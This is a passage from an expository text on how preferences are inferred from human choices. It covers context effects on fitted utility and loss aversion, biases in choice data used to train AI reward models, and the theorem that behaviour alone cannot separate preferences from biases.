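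Decision by sampling also offers an explanation for why utility functions for money usually flatten as the sums grow. Most payments into bank accounts are small, so a rise from £100 to £200 passes many more remembered sums than a rise from £900 to £1,000. Under this theory, the flattening reflects the sums a person has come across rather than her taste for money, which is the usual interpretation, and a different history would have given her a different curve.

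### Changing the shape of a utility function

Stewart and colleagues tested this by varying the prizes offered to 41 psychology students, who chose between pairs of gambles, such as a 60% chance of £200 or £10 for certain. Most of the prizes were low for one group (£10, £20, £50, £100, £200 and £500) and high for the other (£10, £310, £410, £460, £490 and £500). Both groups saw the same five probabilities, from 20% to 100%. Each student made 150 choices and played two of the chosen gambles for real, at an exchange rate that capped winnings at £5.

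£200 is larger than four of the other five prizes in the low set, while £310 is larger than only one of the other five in the high set. So if the students judged prizes purely by their rank in the experiment, those shown the low set would value £200 more than those shown the high set would value £310.

To estimate utilities, the researchers assumed that the probability of choosing the safer gamble is

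$$P(\text{safer})=\frac{b\,[q\,u(y)]^{\gamma}}{b\,[q\,u(y)]^{\gamma}+[p\,u(x)]^{\gamma}}$$

where the safer gamble pays y with probability q and the riskier one pays x with probability p. The number γ sets how closely choices follow expected utility, and b allows for a general liking for safe gambles. Apart from b, this is the Bradley-Terry formula, with γ times the logarithm of each gamble's expected utility in place of its utility.

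The fitted utility function flattened as prizes rose for the group shown mostly low prizes, and steepened for the group shown mostly high ones. As predicted, £200 had a higher utility in the first group than £310 had in the second. Stewart and colleagues then compared the mostly low prizes with evenly spaced ones, testing 56 students in one version and 124 people online in another. The fitted utilities of £100 and £200, which appeared in both sets, were higher for people who saw the mostly low prizes. In the online version, the difference in overall curvature was only borderline.

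The range of probabilities shown had a similar effect. In one experiment with 36 students, some saw probabilities of 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 50% and 99%, while others saw 1%, 50%, 90%, 95%, 98% and 99%. The fitted weight on a 50% chance was higher in the first group. A milder version with 35 students gave different weights at 30% and 70%, but no clear difference in curvature.

The team also had students choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. Changing the sums offered reshaped the utility function for money in samples of 40 and 19 students. In a sample of 30, students who saw mostly short delays appeared to discount money due in two or six months more heavily than those who saw evenly spaced delays.

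The samples were small, but the effects were large. Stewart and colleagues estimate that changing the set of options made about as much difference as changing the person. They add that the design of earlier studies may have produced the results, because researchers tend to space questions most closely where they expect a curve to be steepest. If people judge by rank, that spacing itself makes the fitted curve steep there.

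### The effect without the mechanism

Stewart later re-examined the result with six other psychologists and economists whose commitment to the theory varied. *Reexamining How Utility and Weighting Functions Get Their Shapes* (Alempaki, Canic and colleagues, 2019) reports 14 new experiments and analyses them together with five of the original ones on money and probability, covering 1,880 people in total. Eight of the new experiments stayed close to the original design, and seven of those reproduced the effect.

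The team then removed the supposed cause in four experiments by having each person answer questions from both sets of prizes or probabilities, shuffled together with nothing to show which set a question came from. The researchers then sorted the answers by set and fitted a separate curve to each. Since everyone had seen only one mixed list, decision by sampling predicts that the two curves will be identical.

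The curves still differed in the usual direction. In each experiment, the researchers measured the difference at one prize or probability, on a scale where the utility of £500 (or the weight of a 99% chance) is 1. The difference averaged 0.13 with the shuffled list and 0.19 when separate groups saw the two sets. Most of the effect seems to arise without any change in people, but the estimates are imprecise, and part of the larger difference could still reflect such a change.

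Alempaki and colleagues also compared choices directly, without fitting a model. In the experiments that compared mostly low prizes with evenly spaced ones, 20 pairs of gambles appeared in both conditions. One pair was an 80% chance of £100 and a 20% chance of £500. In the mostly low set, £100 is higher than three of the other five prizes, but in the evenly spaced set it is the lowest. People who saw the mostly low set should therefore choose the 80% chance of £100 more often. Across the 20 pairs, each answered by at least 300 people in each condition, people who saw that set chose the safer gamble slightly less often. Their odds of choosing it were 0.90 times those of the other group, which is like a fall from 50% to 47%.

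The fitted utilities differed a lot, but the choices hardly differed, and the small difference was in the opposite direction to the theory's prediction. A misspecified model could explain this. The team simulated 200 people who all had the same fixed utility function, then fitted curves to their choices. When the simulated errors were of similar size in every choice, the fit recovered the true function from either set of prizes. When the errors grew with the range of prizes in a choice, which the fitted model doesn't allow for, the two curves separated as they had in the experiments.

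The same pattern appeared in another simulation, in which people followed expected utility except for an extra tendency to play safe in a few high-stakes choices. Those choices occurred only among the evenly spaced prizes. Neither simulation shows which errors the students actually made. Alempaki and colleagues point out that the right model would in principle remove the dependence on the question set, but that nobody may be able to find it.

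Their 20 pairs don't rule out that people sometimes respond to the range. In Stewart's 2009 experiment, everyone also answered an identical question, and there the preference reversed. In a 2011 study that Stewart and colleagues describe, Christoph Ungemach and his co-authors offered shoppers leaving a supermarket a choice between a small chance of £1.50 and a larger chance of 50p. Shoppers who had mostly bought items priced between those two sums tended to choose the £1.50, as they would if many of the prices they remembered fell between the two prizes. However, the shoppers chose their own purchases, so those who bought different things may have differed in other ways too.

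### Loss aversion

A larger dispute concerns loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Researchers measure it by offering people gambles with a 50% chance of winning one sum and a 50% chance of losing another. They fit

$$\log\frac{P(\text{accept})}{P(\text{reject})}=a+g\cdot\text{gain}-l\cdot\text{loss}$$

and report the ratio λ = l/g. If λ is 2, a possible loss of $10 cancels a possible gain of $20. If λ is 1, losses and gains count equally. The constant a captures any general tendency to accept or reject gambles whatever the sums involved.

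An influential 2007 brain-imaging study found a typical λ of 1.93, using gains of up to $40 and losses of up to $20. Walasek and Stewart (2014), in *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse*, pointed out that people would produce almost the same λ if they judged amounts by rank, because a $10 loss and a $20 gain are each halfway up their ranges and so would balance. If people judge by rank, λ should be 1 when the ranges are equal and 0.5 when they are swapped.

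They ran four experiments with different ranges. The wide range went up to $40 and the narrow one up to $20, except in the third experiment, where the wide range went up to $60. The first three experiments used hypothetical gambles and online participants. The fourth was in a laboratory, and participants could play one gamble for a tenth of the stated sums. The table gives the median λ in each condition.

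| Experiment | People analysed | Wide gains, narrow losses | Equal ranges | Narrow gains, wide losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 323 | 1.79 | 1.00 (narrow), 1.02 (wide) | 0.88 |
| Exact repeat | 382 | 1.59 | 1.01 (narrow), 1.02 (wide) | 0.81 |
| More unequal ranges | 401 | 2.28 | not tested | 1.01 |
| Laboratory, real money | 82 | 1.81 | 1.23 (wide) | 0.93 |

Loss aversion appeared when gains had the wider range and mostly vanished when the ranges were equal. The evidence for a reversal was weaker. No estimate of λ, the weight on losses relative to gains, came near 0.5, and only the exact replication had a 95% confidence interval entirely below 1. With the more unequal ranges, λ should have fallen to a third but stayed at about 1.

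Range and rank changed together in these experiments. In *Context-Dependent Sensitivity to Losses* (2018), Walasek and Stewart separated them by keeping the range fixed and changing only where the amounts clustered within it. They had also come to doubt that λ could be estimated reliably, so they measured overall willingness to accept gambles instead. They plotted all possible gambles on a chart of gains against losses and measured the share of the chart where the person was more likely to accept than reject.

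Decision by sampling predicted a difference of 0.54 between the two conditions if people compared sums only with other sums in the experiment. The three new experiments gave differences of 0.08, 0.12 and 0.07. Showing people all the possible sums on the screen didn't increase the effect. When the researchers varied the range again, the difference was 0.08 instead of the predicted 0.50, with a confidence interval that included zero, and people remained loss-averse in both conditions. When they reanalysed their four earlier experiments with the new measure, the differences were larger, at 0.18 to 0.26, but only one experiment showed a reversal.

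Walasek and Stewart suggest that people also compare the sums with others they remember from outside the experiment, which would weaken the effect. That is plausible, but nobody measured those memories. Without such measurements, the theory predicts the direction of the effect but not its size, so a much wider range of results would fit it.

### The argument over common gambles

André and de Langhe (2021), in *No Evidence for Loss Aversion Disappearance and Reversal*, objected that the 2014 estimates of λ came from different gambles in different conditions, so the estimates could differ because of the gambles rather than the people. When they analysed only the gambles common to all conditions, the differences in λ disappeared. They also simulated three kinds of decision-maker whose choices departed from the fitted model, and found that changing the gambles could make λ fall to 1 or below.

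Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2021) replied in *Acceptance of Mixed Gambles Is Sensitive to the Range of Gains and Losses Experienced*. They accepted that comparing λ across different gambles had been a mistake, and agreed that λ doesn't differ on the common gambles. But they reported that people's willingness to accept those common gambles differs greatly between conditions, in the direction decision by sampling predicts.

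A 50–50 gamble to win or lose $16, which appeared in all four conditions of the original experiment, shows why. The narrow range ran from $6 to $20 in steps of $2, so $16 was larger than five of the other seven amounts. The wide range ran from $12 to $40 in steps of $4, so $16 was larger than only one. With wide gains and narrow losses, $16 is one of the smallest gains and one of the largest losses, so people should tend to reject the gamble. They should tend to accept it when the ranges are swapped.

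The range of options might make people accept a gamble more often by changing the constant a, their general readiness to accept, without changing λ, the relative weight on losses. In correspondence with Walasek and his co-authors, André and de Langhe suggested a way to check this. For gambles with equal gains and losses, rejections should rise faster with the stakes when loss aversion is stronger. They found that rejections rose at the same rate in every condition, which counts against a change in loss aversion.

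Walasek, Mullett and Stewart reply that this kind of task can't reliably separate loss aversion from a general readiness to accept. They found that estimates of λ for the same person can differ drastically between two random halves of one set of gambles. Also, only $12, $16 and $20 appear in both ranges of the original experiment, so only nine of the 64 gambles in each condition were common to all four conditions. Finding no difference in λ on so few gambles is weak evidence that loss aversion stayed the same.

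André and de Langhe (2021) responded in *How (Not) to Test Theory With Data* that researchers should look for data that only their theory predicts, not ignore data that contradict it, and fix flawed experiments. They concluded that the reply they were answering added nothing new about where loss aversion comes from or how stable it is.

Their point about unique predictions matters because a much simpler habit would also produce the difference in acceptance. Suppose people try to accept about half of the gambles they see. When gains are wide and losses narrow, most gambles are attractive, so a chance to win or lose $16 falls in the rejected half. When the ranges are swapped, most gambles are bad, and the same one falls in the accepted half. This habit doesn't require ranking gains and losses separately. Still, whatever the psychological explanation, people's choices did shift with the range.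 Groups that Walasek and Stewart had formed at random responded differently to identical gambles, and a misspecified model can't explain the difference because the comparison involves no model.

### Asking some of the same questions in every condition

Both disputes depended on questions that happened to appear in more than one condition. A researcher can deliberately include a common set of questions in every condition, mixed in with the questions that differ, and assign people to conditions at random. The researcher can then start by comparing the raw answers to the common questions. If they differ by more than chance, people have responded to the surrounding options. If they match but the utilities fitted to the full sets differ, the difference probably comes from the fit. Both effects can occur in the same experiment, and the raw answers help show how much of the difference in utilities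 comes from each.

The shuffled list that Alempaki and colleagues used provides a complementary check. The same person answers all the questions in the same surroundings, so a systematic difference between curves fitted to the two halves of the list must come from the questions and the model.

Experimenters need to plan which gambles the conditions share, because the overlap that arises by chance may be too small to use. In the experiment with gains and losses of up to $60, one list of sums ran from $6 to $20 in steps of $2 and the other from $18 to $60 in steps of $6. Only $18 is on both lists, so the two conditions could share just one gamble, a chance to win or lose $18. That is enough to compare how often people accept the gamble, but not to tell whether they accept it because losses bother them less or because they have become more willing to accept any gamble. To separate these explanations,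 the conditions must share gambles in which gains and losses vary independently over a reasonable range.

Including the same questions in different sets can reveal that choices have shifted, but not which choices reflect the underlying preference. Suppose someone accepts a gamble after seeing many bad ones but rejects it after seeing many good ones. If the surrounding gambles are a frame, her choices are inconsistent across frames, so a standard that requires consistency can't identify her preference. Matching the gambles to those she will face later doesn't settle the matter, since her later choice may be just as sensitive to the options around it. Stewart and colleagues allow that people may have stable values which the surrounding options distort, or may only compare options with whatever comes to mind. In the second case, no set of questions would be free of the effect, because people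 would have no fixed utility function to uncover.

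## What goes wrong when choices are observed rather than elicited?

Psychologists who run gambling experiments know which gambles they offered and to whom, but a company with a log of purchases, clicks or votes often doesn't know what the options were or who was offered them. Nobody designed the questions in such a log, so its contents depend on where people happened to be, what they noticed and what they had come to do. When those circumstances also affect the choice, as they often do, a learner can draw the wrong conclusions about people's preferences, even from a log that covers millions of people.

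*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) applies survey statisticians' list of errors to AI systems trained on human behaviour. The people in the data may differ from the people a developer cares about, some people may refuse to answer, and the data may omit things that influenced the answers. Of the errors on the list, only sampling error shrinks as the data grow. The paper concludes that developers should train AI systems on explicit principles rather than on observed behaviour. That goes further than the statistics require, because someone who knows how the data were produced can correct some of these errors. Economists developed one such correction in the 1970s.

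### Sampling people by what they chose

Transport planners want to know why some people take the bus and others drive. Where few people take the bus, a random sample of households contains hardly any passengers, so it is cheaper to interview people on buses and in car parks. Economists call this choice-based sampling, because a person's choice affects their chance of being sampled.

Suppose 10% of travellers take the bus, but the planners conduct half of their interviews on buses. They then fit a logit model, which is the Bradley-Terry formula with each utility built up from features such as fare and journey time. It also has a constant for whatever else people like or dislike about buses. Interviewing too many passengers multiplies every traveller's apparent odds of taking the bus by the same factor:

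$$\frac{0.5/0.1}{0.5/0.9}=9$$

The fitted constant is therefore too high by ln 9, or about 2.2. Someone who takes the bus one day in ten appears to take it every other day. If the logit model describes the travellers correctly, the estimated effects of fare and journey time are still right, because the error is entirely in the constant. Otherwise, those estimates can be wrong too.

In 1977 Charles Manski and Steven Lerman showed how to correct this sampling bias by weighting each interview. The weight is the choice's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. That is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for the bus and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for the car, so 500 interviews of each kind count as 100 passengers and 900 drivers. With enough data, the weighted fit matches the one that a random sample of travellers would have given. The weights don't correct bias in the travellers' own choices, so a man who drives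 out of habit when the bus would suit him better still counts as preferring to drive.

To calculate the weights, the planners must also know what share of the population makes each choice, and must have interviewed some people who made each one. For preference data on AI systems, these shares are often unknown. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a French government website of the same name, modelled on Chatbot Arena, where visitors type a prompt and can vote for the better of two answers. By February 2026 the site had collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes. Voting is optional, and if visitors are more likely to vote when one answer annoys them, the votes will exaggerate how often answers annoy people. Nobody knows how the visitors who left without voting would have voted, so the weights can't be calculated.

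Nobody can reweight compar:IA's votes by type of person, because the site doesn't ask visitors for their age, occupation or education. It leaves these questions out to protect privacy and make the site easy to use. Termignon and colleagues think the visitors are unusually interested in AI, and that many avoid asking about confidential work because the site may publish their prompts.

Analysts can introduce the same kind of selection when they clean the data. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed votes on answers to scientific questions. They left out ties and pairs in which both answers were bad, because they needed a clear preference to explain. That was reasonable for their purpose, but leaving out ties can mislead anyone estimating how much better one answer is. If 94 people out of 100 call two answers equal, five prefer the first and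 one prefers the second, the remaining votes favour the first by 5 to 1, which the Bradley-Terry model turns into a utility gap of 1.6. Counting each tie as half a win for each answer would give a gap of 0.08.

### Options the person never considered

Even a learner with a representative sample of choices can be wrong about what people were choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper in front of two packs of peanuts. One is cheap and plain and contains more peanuts. The other is expensive and has flashy packaging. She notices only the second, so she buys it. A robot that assumes she considered both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

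Watching a shopper for longer doesn't correct for the options she fails to notice. If she notices the cheap pack on one visit in five, and always buys it when she does, she buys the flashy pack four times as often as the cheap one. The Bradley-Terry model then gives the flashy pack a utility ln 4, or about 1.4, higher than the cheap pack's, even though she would choose the cheap pack every time if she saw both.

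Freedman and colleagues tested different versions of this mistake in simulations. A person demonstrated a route across a grid containing lava, and a robot used the route to infer how she felt about lava and longer travel times. The robot assumed she had picked from a certain set of routes, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula extended to many options, but she had actually picked the best route from a different set.

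The researchers measured regret, the reward the robot loses by planning with what it inferred from the wrong choice set instead of the right one. Negative regret means the mistake helped. The table gives the average regret over 24 randomly generated cases of each kind. The "best route" is the best in either set.

| Could the person have chosen the best route? | Choice set the robot assumed | Mean regret |
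|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too small | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too large | −0.04 |
| Yes | Partly overlapping | −0.001 |
| No | Too large | 0.23 |
| No | Partly overlapping | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the average of 2.06 comes from a few large failures, the worst with a regret of 24.7. These failures happen when the person's choice is the worst of all the routes the robot assumes she had. In one example, she had only two routes, both bad, and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed that she had turned down shorter routes with less lava, and concluded that she wanted to spend a long time in lava.

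The averages near zero are weak evidence that mistakes about the choice set are harmless. Freedman and colleagues proved that these mistakes cancel out exactly under two conditions: the person would choose the same route from either set, and the robot is as likely to mistake the first set for the second as the second for the first. Individual mistakes still helped or hurt, and the biases of real people may always push in the same direction. When the researchers gave the simulated person a plausible habit, considering only routes that end at the goal, the regret was 0.67.

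They suggest that a robot should err towards assuming a large choice set, which makes the worst kind of mistake less likely. This makes sense when the person chooses well from a short list, but it wouldn't help in the peanuts example, where the robot already assumes one pack too many. The robot would do better to learn from choices between options the person has certainly looked at, such as the pairs of video clips that Christiano and colleagues showed their contractors.

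A learner can also go wrong by counting similar options separately. Andreea Bobu, Dexter Scobee and colleagues (2020) examined this problem in *LESS is More* for robots that learn from human movements. Suppose a person reaches past an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time. If the robot's list of possible movements has one on the left and nine almost identical ones on the right, all equally good, the usual formula predicts that she will go left one time in ten. To match what she does, the robot must give the left movement a utility ln 9 higher than the others, the same error as with the buses. Near-duplicates also cause trouble in comparison data, but those are options somebody actually compared, while these nine movements exist only in the robot's list.

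Bobu and colleagues changed the formula so that similar movements share probability. The new formula explained people's movements better in a user study and led to more accurate inferences in simple simulations where the true reward was known.

Economists who study sales face the problem of unseen options. A dataset may list every popular cereal and lump all other breakfasts into one "outside option". Liao, Saito and Sandroni (2026), in *Random Utility with Aggregation*, analyse what happens when the contents of that option vary and the economist can't see them. In some of their simulations, one cereal has a utility of 2, another has a utility of 1, and the other breakfasts have utilities of 3 or 0.

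Suppose one town sells only the better cereal, and everyone's alternative is the breakfast worth 3. People there buy the cereal 27% of the time. In another town, which sells only the worse cereal, the alternative is worth 0 and people buy the cereal 73% of the time. An economist who assumes "something else" is worth the same in both towns will conclude that the worse cereal is 2 points better, when it is 1 point worse. Liao and colleagues also found reversals in their simulations, which added a market selling both cereals.

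Lumping options together is provably safe if the contents of the group don't vary with the other options available, or if the grouped options sit next to each other in everybody's ranking. Neither condition is likely to hold for a streaming service that records when viewers switch off, since it can't tell whether a viewer left for a party or because she was falling asleep.

### Users who write the prompts they judge

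On compar:IA and similar sites, the same person writes a prompt and judges the answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that this can make it hard to separate the effect of an answer from the effect of who asked for it. Medical experts, for example, ask more specialised questions and are also more likely to enjoy technical answers. Expertise is then a confounder because it influences both which texts a person judges and how they judge them.

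Suppose experts pick a technical answer over a plain one 90% of the time and other people do so 20% of the time. If experts write 80% of the specialised prompts, technical answers win 76% of the votes on those prompts, even though the non-experts who write them pick the plain answer 80% of the time. A developer might wrongly conclude from the overall result that specialised questions call for technical answers, whoever asks them.

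Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat the prompt and the two answers like a treatment in a medical trial, and ask when we can infer from people's votes how they would judge texts they never saw. They list three assumptions that together are enough to make this inference.

- **Consistency:** the recorded vote is the one the person would give if shown that prompt and those answers.
- **No hidden confounding:** which texts people judge is unrelated to how they would judge them, at least among people who look alike in the data.
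- **Positivity:** every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing, for every kind of person in the data.

Positivity cannot be met if taken literally, because people can write endlessly many prompts and the data contain only a few. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore replace it with two weaker assumptions. A limited number of features, such as topic, accuracy and tone, must capture everything about the texts that affects the vote, and every combination of those features must have some chance of appearing. The learner can then predict a vote on a new answer from votes on old answers with the same features.

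Features that nearly always go together still cause difficulties. If two features follow a bell curve and have a correlation of ρ, the share of pairs in which one answer is better on the first feature and worse on the second is

$$\frac{1}{2}-\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

When two features are unrelated, each option is better on one of them in 50% of pairs. When their correlation is 0.9, this is true of only 14% of pairs. Only these pairs show how people trade one feature off against the other, so a learner with strongly correlated data has few useful examples.

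To measure the effect, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar took answers that had been scored for truthfulness and for following instructions. They generated artificial choices in which truthfulness made up a quarter of the reward and following instructions three quarters. They trained each reward model on 15,000 of these choices, without the scores. When the correlation between the two scores in the training data rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new pairs similar to the training data fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. On pairs where the two features conflicted, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. The correlation in the original collection of answers was 0.63, so the problem can also arise without an artificially high correlation.

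Kobalczyk and van der Schaar ran their experiment on confounding with the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that Siththaranjan and colleagues had studied. The two groups of labellers had written different kinds of prompts, and Siththaranjan and colleagues had added artificial labels for how each group would have judged the other's prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could test predictions against these labels. They then varied how often the labeller's aim matched the type of prompt in the training data.

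| Aim matches prompt type in training | Basic model, mismatched test cases | Basic model, matched test cases | Model trained to ignore prompt type, mismatched test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no confounding) | 60.0% | 60.9% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 64.2% | 58.9% |
| 100% (full confounding) | 54.9% | 64.1% | 53.5% |

The basic model got better at predicting how people would judge familiar kinds of prompts but worse at predicting how they would judge unfamiliar kinds. A developer who tests a reward model on more votes from the same website could therefore see its accuracy rise as the confounding gets worse.

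The model trained to ignore the prompt type had an advantage as long as the training data contained some mismatched cases. Without any, it did slightly worse than the basic model, because nothing in the data distinguished the effect of the prompt from that of the labeller's aim. The researchers also gave all the models information that a website usually lacks, namely what each labeller was judging.

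Assigning prompts to people at random would break the link between what they ask and what they like, but they would then judge answers to questions they never asked and may not care about. On compar:IA, visitors use the site's suggested prompts for fewer than 6% of queries, so the questions are realistic, but nothing protects the data from confounding.

### Length, lists and citations

A reward model can learn to favor any feature that is more common in winning answers, including length and layout. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train many leading open reward models. When only one of the two answers used a list or similar structure, people chose that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

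An answer with a list may also be better organised or more complete, so those figures don't show that people like lists or jargon. To separate the effects, Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers so that they differed mainly in one feature: length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each feature, they collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs and compared the majority judgment with those of reward models and of language models used as judges.

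The reward models chose the structured answer 89.5% of the time. People evidently liked structured answers too, since the models' choices differed from theirs in only about 15% of cases, the lowest rate for any feature. For jargon and vagueness, the choices differed more than half the time. Across all five features, the amount of a feature had a slight negative correlation with people's preferences (−0.12 on average) and a stronger positive correlation with the reward model's (+0.36).

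People appeared to like structure less and jargon more in the ordinary training data than in the rewritten pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that a feature stands out more when it is the main difference between two answers than when it is mixed with other features, as it is in ordinary data. This would explain the difference in results, but it would not show which set of judgments is closer to the underlying preference. A reader who notices jargon only when it is made obvious may not mind it much in practice.

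Hou and colleagues studied the effect of citations using votes from two collections of answers to scientific questions. SciArena provided 12,249 comparisons judged by 102 researchers, and ResearchQA provided 169 judged by people who had doctorates or were working towards them. The team fitted a Bradley-Terry-type model to estimate each feature's effect while holding the others constant. For each feature, the table shows the percentage-point change in an answer's chance of winning when its lead over the other answer grows by one standard deviation.

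| Feature of the answer | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Citations spread over more sources | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| More citations in total | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| Greater length | −1.2 (not significant) | +21.4 |
| More content missing from the other answer | +4.2 | not significant |
| More mismatches between text and reference list | not measured | −10.1 |

Readers in both collections seem to have liked a variety of sources but disliked a clutter of references. The length effects differ so much between the collections that neither can serve as a general correction for "length bias". Every ResearchQA comparison was between the same two language models, so the length effect there may partly reflect other differences between them. Hou and colleagues stress that their results are correlations and don't show that citations caused anyone's vote.

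Developers often use language models instead of people to judge answers to save money, which changes these effects. On SciArena, the four models that Hou and colleagues tested favoured answers with varied sources by 5.2 to 7.5 points, while people favoured them by 1.8. On ResearchQA, none of the four showed people's strong dislike of mismatched references.

A learner who finds that length or style affects choices still has to decide whether to remove that effect. A mismatch between the text and the reference list may be a sign of invented sources, so penalising it is good judgment. Preferring a longer answer may be good judgment or a bias, depending on whether the extra length is useful.

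### Automatic behaviour

People often click, scroll and tap without much thought, and websites record these actions in far greater numbers than considered decisions. In *Automating Automaticity* (2023), Amanda Agan, Diag Davenport, Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan argue that algorithms trained on such data learn prejudices that the users would disown. They draw on psychological research suggesting that snap decisions are usually more prejudiced than slow ones. In a laboratory experiment, they found that algorithms trained on more automatic choices were more biased.

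They then audited two Facebook algorithms in the United States and India. News Feed, which ranked friends' posts, learned from fairly automatic behaviour such as reacting to a post while scrolling. People You May Know suggested new friends, and people decide more deliberately whether to add a friend. The team found that News Feed favoured users' own groups. White users in the United States were less likely to see posts by their Black friends, for example, as were Muslim users in India to see posts by their Hindu friends. They detected no such bias in People You May Know.

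The audit compares two products with different purposes and different data, so it can't show on its own that automatic behaviour caused the difference. The laboratory experiment makes that explanation more plausible, because the researchers compared algorithms that learned from more and less automatic choices. Together, the results support learning from decisions that people stop to think about. Such decisions are much rarer than clicks, though, and deliberation has its own distortions, since people may add a friend out of politeness or choose a film to impress someone.

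*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, 2022) considers a platform that wants to make its users happy but can only see how much they use it. In the model, a user has an impulsive side, which wants the next item whenever it is tempting, and a deliberate side, which cares whether the time is well spent. Both influence how long the user stays.

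In a simplified version with invented numbers, a woman opens an app to read some posts that are worth 12 points to her, net of her time. After she finishes them, and after each extra post, she impulsively reads another with probability p. Each extra post wastes time worth 1 point to her. The expected number of extra posts is p/(1 − p).

| Chance of reading another post | Expected extra posts | Value of the visit to her |
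|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 3 |
| 0.95 | 19 | −7 |

A platform that treats reading time as a measure of preference will count the change from the first row to the second as an improvement, although it removes most of the value she gets from her visits. In the third row, her visits leave her worse off, and she will delete the app if she realises this. Kleinberg and his co-authors show that their full model can produce both long sessions that users get little from and engagement that climbs steadily until people suddenly quit.

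More engagement isn't always a bad sign in the model. If the platform added more posts worth her time, she would stay longer and be better off. Reading time alone can't distinguish this from a more tempting feed. Her decision to open the app is more informative because her deliberate side makes it, but it reveals a problem late. She keeps coming back as long as a visit is worth anything to her, so the only difference the platform sees between a visit worth 11 points and one worth 3 is that the second lasts longer.

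## Can choice data alone tell a preference from a bias?

Suppose a learner had no sampling problem because it knew what a person would do in every possible situation, including how each frame, mood and set of options would change her choice. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that even this learner can't work out what she wants unless it assumes something about her that her behaviour can't confirm. This result goes further than anything Armstrong claimed when he argued with Mennen about sampling three years earlier.

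### Planners and reward functions

Mindermann and Armstrong describe a person as a pair. One half is a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation. The other half is a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains everything that comes between wanting and doing, such as skill, forgetfulness, false beliefs and biases. Together they produce the person's policy π, the full list of what she does in each situation:

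$$p(R)=\pi$$

The learner knows a person's policy, π, and tries to infer their reward function, R. Suppose a woman can drive to work or catch the train, and always drives. At least three combinations of preference and bias fit her behaviour.

| Planner | Reward for driving | Reward for the train | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the option with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Drives |
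| Indifferent: drives whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Drives |
| Anti-rational: takes the option with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Drives |

A robot built to serve her would look after her car if it inferred the first pair, conclude that nothing it did mattered to her if it inferred the second, and hide her keys if it inferred the third.

Few people would believe the last two rows, but more plausible pairs cause the same difficulty. She might be happier on the train but drive out of habit, in which case the train has the higher reward and her planner repeats yesterday's choice. Or she might overestimate how often the train is late.

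The general theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward function is. So behaviour alone doesn't rule out a single reward function. In terms of probability, the learner needs to calculate

$$P(\pi\mid R)=\sum_{p}P(\pi\mid R,p)\,P(p)$$

and it can't do so without P(p), the probability it gave each planner before seeing any behaviour.

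Acting cautiously doesn't help much either. Suppose all rewards lie between −1 and 1. If the robot always puts the woman on the train, driving might have been worth 1 to her and the train −1, so she would lose 2 points, the maximum possible. If the robot tosses a coin each morning, she loses 1 point on average in the worst case. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that whatever a machine does, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the maximum possible.

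### Watching the person in more situations

Some ambiguity about rewards is harmless. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which action is best. Other ambiguity disappears when the learner sees choices in more situations. If the woman drives because she is in a hurry, she should switch to the train when the roads are jammed, but if she drives because she enjoys it, she may keep driving.

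*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows why choice probabilities alone can't determine rewards. With 10 situations and 4 possible actions in each, there are 40 rewards to find. The probabilities of the four actions must add up to 1, so each situation supplies only three independent numbers, or 30 in all. The economist has to supply the other ten, for instance by fixing the reward of one action in every situation. Alternatively, a 2021 proof shows that two environments are enough to determine the rewards up to a constant, as long as actions have sufficiently different consequences in each.

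These results all assume a known planner. If the planner is also unknown, observing more situations doesn't help. The anti-rational pair is the rational pair with both halves reversed, and the two reversals cancel out in every situation, so both pairs predict the same actions from the woman when the roads are jammed, petrol is free or the train is on strike. The indifferent planner is a list of her actions, which can have an entry for every situation.

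The theorem matters for sampling because two planner-reward pairs that agree about every possible choice give every possible dataset the same probability, so no query distribution can provide evidence for one over the other. The learners in earlier examples got answers because they assumed the Bradley-Terry model, and their answers depended on the questions because the model was false. A learner could avoid that dependence by allowing for every possible planner, but then every reward function would fit. Mennen had asked for a way of sampling that reveals preferences and ignores biases. Any argument that a method does this must assume something about which choices to trust, as economists do when they assume that choices reveal preferences if they stay the same when the framing changes.

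Asking the woman what she wants is useful, but the theorem still applies, because her answer is also behaviour and the policy π already includes her answer to every question. "I'd rather take the train" is evidence about her preferences only if the learner assumes that she knows what she wants and is telling the truth.

Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion without a theorem in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum. In his "easy" problem, the learner has unlimited computing power and a table of what a human would do after any sequence of observations, and only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the human wants. Christiano thought even this problem was wide open.

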